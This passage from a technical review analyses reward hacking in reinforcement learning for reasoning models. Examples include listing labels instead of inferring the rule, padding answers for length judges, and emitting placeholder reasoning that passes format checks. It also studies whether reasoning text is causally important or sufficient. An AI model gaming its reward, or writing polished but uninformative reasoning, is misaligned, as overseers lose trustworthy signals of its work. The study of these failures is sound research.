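A model can exploit a flaw only if it can produce the response that triggers it. A weak model may be unable to write a convincing false proof or work out how to alter a test program. As it improves, it can produce more of these responses.

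Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from the strongest ones, presumably because the stronger models made more convincing mistakes. The test shows that the verifier was less reliable on stronger models' answers, but it did not involve reinforcement learning, so it does not show that a model learned to exploit the verifier. For verifiers that have a reference answer, Gupta and Joshi treat it as a hypothesis that errors grow as the model improves.

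Helff and others found more direct evidence in logic puzzles. Their models had to infer a general rule, but the verifier checked only whether the rule gave each example the right label. Some models listed the labels instead of finding the rule, and did so more often with more reasoning and longer training. The training reward and the true reward began to diverge around step 250. A stricter verifier that tested whether the rule still worked in an equivalent version of the puzzle kept the two rewards close.

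Greater ability can also reduce cheating, because a model gains less by cheating on problems it can solve honestly. But general ability alone doesn't determine whether a model cheats. In the experiment with overwritten tests, Llama-3.1-8B resisted cheating even after fine-tuning on the contaminated solutions, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

### Reward models in place of an answer check

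*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared scorers while training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. Three were reward models that rate a response's overall quality. In another run, a rule checked the final number on mathematics questions, and other scorers handled the other tasks. The table shows accuracy on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH).

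| Scorer | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.0% | 19.8% |
| Skywork reward model based on Llama | 0.0% | 35.8% |
| Seed-X reward model | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| Skywork reward model based on Qwen | 0.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 92.0% | 56.2% |
| Rule that checks the final number | 95.3% | 53.8% |

A model that can solve 72.6% of competition problems can still do grade-school arithmetic, so scores of exactly zero on GSM8K suggest that the evaluation program couldn't read the answers, although the scores alone can't establish this. If so, the layout drifted under the reward models because they didn't need to extract a number, while the rule rewarded the model for keeping its answers readable.

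Feng and colleagues say that their own system, which selects or writes a scorer for each question, was more robust to format and verbosity hacking than the alternatives, including GPT-5 as a judge. Training with the GPT-5 judge made responses about a third longer on average for both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. This may be partly because the judge scores longer answers higher, though some of the extra text could have been useful.

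The rule did not protect every model. Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K accuracy fell from 60.5% to 42.4% in the run that used it, but rose to 72.0% with the GPT-5 judge. The run with the rule also used different rewards for the other tasks, so the rule for mathematics may not have caused the fall.

### What makes a reward cheap to game

An auxiliary term is easy to game if a model can satisfy it without solving the task. Putting a guess in the right tags or filling a response with blank lines takes almost no skill. A verifier is similarly easy to game if it accepts a response such as "Thought Process:", which a model can produce without attempting the problem. Producing an answer that is off by one usually takes more skill.

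The number of reward terms is a poor measure of how easily a model can exploit the reward. *Chart-RVR* compared several sets of rewards on the same starting model. With rewards for accuracy, format and length, the model averaged 49.3% across six benchmarks. Adding rewards for identifying the type of chart and reconstructing its data raised the average to 61.1%, and another reward for following reference reasoning raised it to 65.2%. A model can't easily reconstruct a chart's data without reading the chart, so these terms rewarded work that also helped it answer the question. No run used the accuracy reward alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether the format and length rewards helped.

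Requiring a correct answer usually makes an auxiliary term harder to game, because a guess then earns the bonus only when it is right. This protection is weak on yes-or-no questions, where guesses are often right. It can also fail elsewhere, as it did with the turn bonus in *FrameThinker*.

Dong and colleagues' experiment with length terms on subjective tasks may be the most direct comparison of how models exploit correctness rewards and auxiliary terms. The model exploited the correctness reward by cutting its reasoning short and the uncapped length bonus by writing nonsense. The uncapped bonus did far more damage, but a capped bonus for longer correct answers improved the model, so the design of the length term mattered more than whether there was one.

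That experiment measured the effects of exploitation but not its frequency. *FrameThinker* compared training with and without a format reward, but it counted actions instead of guesses. To compare hacking rates, a team would have to train the same model on the same task with and without the auxiliary term, then count the responses that earned reward without doing the intended work. Gupta and Joshi recommend recording a trusted score alongside the training reward, which would show when the two diverge. The trusted score has to cover whatever the auxiliary term was meant to improve. A score that measures only final answers will not detect a model that gets the right label but pads its explanation.

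## What a correctness reward leaves out of the reasoning text

A model can answer correctly and still write reasoning that is of no use to a reader. The text may be hard to follow, skip steps someone would need to check the answer, or have played no part in producing the answer. An outcome reward doesn't penalize these faults, so an auxiliary term that corrects them can be worth having even if it doesn't improve accuracy, at least for people who rely on the reasoning to find errors or decide whether to trust an answer.

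Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured two of these faults in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, then tested whether the reasoning affected the answer and whether it contained enough information for another model to reach an answer.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on what it has written. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after the first *k* tokens and make the model answer at once. They record $p_k$, the probability that the model then gives to the answer it reached with its full reasoning. They repeat this for every *k* up to *T*, the length of the whole text, and calculate

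$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. With base-2 logarithms it cannot exceed 1.

Suppose a model gives its final answer a probability of 0.9 after the full reasoning, and researchers cut that reasoning at ten evenly spaced points. If the probability was already 0.9 at the first point, CIR is 0, because the model would have given the same answer without the rest of it. If the probability stayed at 0.1 until the last point, CIR is 0.48.

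If the model finds the answer after the second point and spends the rest of the text checking it, CIR is only 0.11. A low score can mean that the model solved the problem early rather than ignored its reasoning. A score very close to 0 is harder to explain by an early solution.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the text leads to an answer by itself. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and give the remaining text to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. If the reasoning is too vague to follow, the answer should change when the question is included.

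The formula compares GPT-4o-mini's two answers only with each other, so two replies of "no answer found" would count as a match. Yu and colleagues describe vague reasoning as scoring near 0, so they presumably treated those replies as failures. They also acknowledge that SR is lenient, because a text can score 1 even if it omits a necessary step. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini gave almost the same scores (correlation 0.97).

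### Training on correctness alone

Yu and colleagues took their tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 kinds of problem that a program can score. They chose tasks that Qwen2.5-3B, their main model, solved some of the time, including small sudokus, matrix rotations and the Tower of Hanoi. They trained the model separately on each task with GRPO, using 20,000 examples and eight rollouts per question, and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

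CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. These results support the modest claim in the paper's title, but not a claim that outcome rewards usually lower either measure, since each held steady or improved on more than half the tasks. Tasks with informative reasoning before training tended to have informative reasoning afterwards.

Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains.

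Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the model that answered directly was about 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned first was 18 points more accurate. Removing the reasoning did not lower accuracy on the first group of tasks, which is stronger evidence than CIR alone that the reasoning wasn't contributing to the answers there.

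GRPO gives the same positive advantage to every token in a correct response, so it can keep reinforcing an explanation that contributes nothing. On mini sudoku, for example, the model learned to restate the rules and write that it would deduce the missing numbers, without deducing any. Llama-3.2-3B's reasoning on another grid puzzle ended up as the words "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's description of the layout, and such a response would pass a format check.

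The problem probably extends beyond one version of the algorithm, since Dr. GRPO produced similarly uninformative text on the five tasks where the team tried it. It seems to depend on the model and the task. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores on most tasks, while SR generally improved for Qwen2.5-7B. On the hardest level of MATH, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. All of these models are small, and a larger one could write more informative reasoning or solve more puzzles without needing written reasoning.

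### A few worked explanations before reinforcement learning

Yu and colleagues next took eight tasks on which both measures had ended close to 0. They asked o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, to explain solutions as if teaching a student, and fine-tuned the starting model on those explanations without the final answers. They then trained it with the same outcome reward. The table gives approximate final scores.

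| Explanations used | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two examples made a clear difference. With larger sets, accuracy also rose, from about 30% without explanations to 50–63%. The explanations evidently taught the model better ways to solve the puzzles and to write about them.

Zeng and colleagues found the opposite effect on accuracy when they fine-tuned a different model before reinforcement learning, so the benefit may depend on the model and the examples. A stronger model or a person also has to write explanations like these, which zero RL is meant to avoid.

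### Rewarding causal importance or sufficiency

The team also tried adding each measure to the outcome reward, without any expert explanations:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

To save computation, CIR was calculated at ten points in the text instead of at every token. Calculating SR required querying GPT-4o-mini during training, and four rollouts were used per question instead of eight.

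Adding either reward improved both measures and left final accuracy about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Each reward worked best at a weight of 1. Three further runs with a CIR weight of 0.8 also ended at about the same accuracy, but the outcome-only model learned faster at first and was still ahead at step 30. The team did not repeat the SR runs because of the cost of GPT-4o-mini.

Here the auxiliary terms were useful because they improved the reasoning text. They were not needed for accuracy, and CIR did not help with speed. The terms also did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks the model almost never solved, because they carry no information about the right answer.

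A model could raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, because GPT-4o-mini would then see the question both times. Yu and colleagues therefore checked the trained models with a stricter version of SR that also removes paraphrases of the question. The scores still improved, so copying can't account for the whole gain.

The printed examples are mixed. When asked to rotate a small matrix, the outcome-only model described a general method that would have turned it the wrong way, while the models trained with CIR and SR wrote out the matrix and rotated it correctly. But on a puzzle about swapping digits to make a binary string alternate, the CIR-trained model listed about 40 apparently invented numbers and gave the answer 557, which would be far too many swaps for a string of ordinary length.

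CIR cannot detect this kind of invention. It is high whenever the answer becomes likely only near the end, even if the text before that is nonsense, so a model could raise its CIR by leaving the answer out until the last line.

SR does not measure whether the reasoning is sound either. One of the MATH problems asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3 - |x|$. After training on correctness alone, the model described the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and gave the area as 4.5. The answer is right, but the region is a square with diagonals of length 3. Another model could easily follow the mistaken triangle to 4.5, so the text would probably count as sufficient, and the error would be caught only by checking the geometry.

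### Language mixing

Reasoning that determines the answer can still be hard for a user to read. R1-Zero's reasoning, for example, mixed English and Chinese, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to a base model that had learned from text in several languages. A reward for the final answer gives the model no incentive to stay in one language.

For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of conversational, readable reasoning. During reinforcement learning, it added the language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. If 100 of 1,000 words are in another language, the reward is 0.9 instead of 1. This difference is small compared with the reward for a correct answer. But when every rollout for a question is correct and properly formatted, language consistency alone determines the GRPO update.

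DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, performance stayed about the same in mathematics and fell slightly in coding. Making the text more readable therefore caused only a small loss in performance in this test, though the loss may differ for the much larger R1.

*Logic-RL* (2025), which trained a model on logic puzzles, reports that responses that mixed languages received lower answer rewards. It concludes that mixing weakens reasoning, but hard puzzles might cause both the mixing and the errors. DeepSeek's experiment is better evidence of what happens when developers discourage mixing, because DeepSeek changed the reward.

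Some teams penalize language mixing much more severely. In the training stage where a reward model scores general responses, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives any response that mixes languages a score 10 below the lowest in the batch. The rule applies when the prompt is entirely in English and covers both the reasoning and the final summary.

A large penalty for mixing languages can hide differences in quality among the other responses. Suppose that in a group of eight, four good responses score 1, three poor ones score 0, and one with mixed languages scores −10. With GRPO's usual normalization, their advantages are +0.50, +0.21 and −2.62. The update encourages even the poor responses, which would have had an advantage of −1.15 without the mixed-language response in the group.

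Language matters more when users don't read English. *Think Natively* (2025) trained a model to reason in the language of the question. Without the language-consistency reward, the model was more accurate but answered every question in English. A benchmark that scores only correctness would show an improvement, although many of the intended users could no longer read the responses.

### Ring-Zero's readable reasoning

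Ring-Zero's developers argue that a sufficiently large model learns to write clear reasoning without help. They compared Ring-Zero, which has a trillion parameters, with GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5-397B on all 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. For each problem, a language model judge read two solutions in random order and chose the more comprehensible one or declared a tie. Its instructions were to consider whether the steps followed from one another, whether the reasons for them were explicit, and whether any claims were invented, and to ignore length and whether the final answer was right.

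The judge preferred Ring-Zero's reasoning to that of each of the four models by a wide margin. This is evidence that the text was well organized. The developers also claim that human readers find it easier to follow, but they did not test this. In addition, a judge may favour numbered steps and headings, which Ring-Zero used often, even when the argument is incomplete.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) raises a related concern that each step may look coherent even though the text omits reasoning that only a strong model could supply. For example, one of Ring-Zero's printed solutions counts sequences of seven numbers that satisfy two conditions. It has clear headings but attributes the crucial totals to "direct enumeration" and similar calculations that it does not show, so a reader can check the final sum but not the numbers in it.

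The developers also fine-tuned two other models on 100,000 of Ring-Zero's solutions. Qwen2.5-32B reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for a version trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. Llama-3.3-70B reached 74.5%, compared with 70.0%. This suggests that other models can learn methods from Ring-Zero's solutions. But Ring-Zero is also more accurate than R1, so the difference may have little to do with how clearly it writes.

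The developers cite Ring-Zero's low token count on the AIME problems that all five models solved as evidence of its efficiency. Limiting the comparison to these problems prevents a model from looking efficient by giving up early, but it also leaves out the hardest problems. Some models outside the comparison may be more concise. On one printed problem, Ring-Zero used 3,301 tokens, GLM-5.1 used 39,192, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 921. A short solution saves the reader time only if it includes the difficult part.

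These results can't be credited to a correctness reward alone, because Ring-Zero's reward also included a format term and its developers fine-tuned the base model on the shortened solutions. The shortening removed circular arguments as well as repetition, so it may have made the text clearer, but the developers don't report the judge's preferences before and after it. They say that simply scaling up the training often led to poor readability.

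### When the reward makes reasoning less informative

The main objection to rewarding how reasoning reads is that it can make the text less informative about how the model reached its answer. A reward for clear, orderly or reassuring text encourages the model to write that way whether or not the text describes what led to the answer.

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found a simple form of this problem when training with two rewards. One depended on whether a detector assigned the whole response to the right language, and the other on a stronger model's judgment of how well the reasoning matched an English solution. The trained model relied on English and Chinese and added enough words from the target language to pass the detector. The same kind of language reward worked well in another method without the second reward, so the combination may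 have caused the problem.

More polished reasoning could also hide useful warnings. In one of Ring-Zero's printed examples, the model can't make sense of a question and writes that it will "wing it" and answer 2. That admission gives readers a reason to distrust the answer, even though it looks careless. A reward for confident, well-organized reasoning would discourage the model from admitting that it is guessing, but might not discourage it from guessing.

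DeepSeek partly guarded against this kind of interference. When it trained R1 to be more helpful, the reward model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning before it. But the harmlessness reward covered the whole response, because harmful content could appear in either part.

The risk depends on what a reward term measures. A text can have the right tags, length and language without addressing the problem. SR and process rewards depend on the content, so they are harder to satisfy with filler, but they can still reward text that the scoring model wrongly rates highly.

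| Term | What it measures | Text that could still score well |
|---|---|---|
| Format reward | Tags and layout | A copied placeholder |
| Length term | Number of tokens | Repetition, or a summary that omits the hard steps |
| Language consistency | Share of words in the target language | Fluent nonsense |
| CIR | How late the final answer becomes likely | Filler that delays the answer |
| SR | Whether another model reaches the same answer with and without the question | A mistaken but complete derivation |
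| Process reward | A scoring model's rating of each step | Wrong steps in convincing language |

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some measures out of the reward and using them only to check the result, as Yu and colleagues did with their stricter version of SR. Training does not directly push the model to satisfy a measure that never affects its reward.
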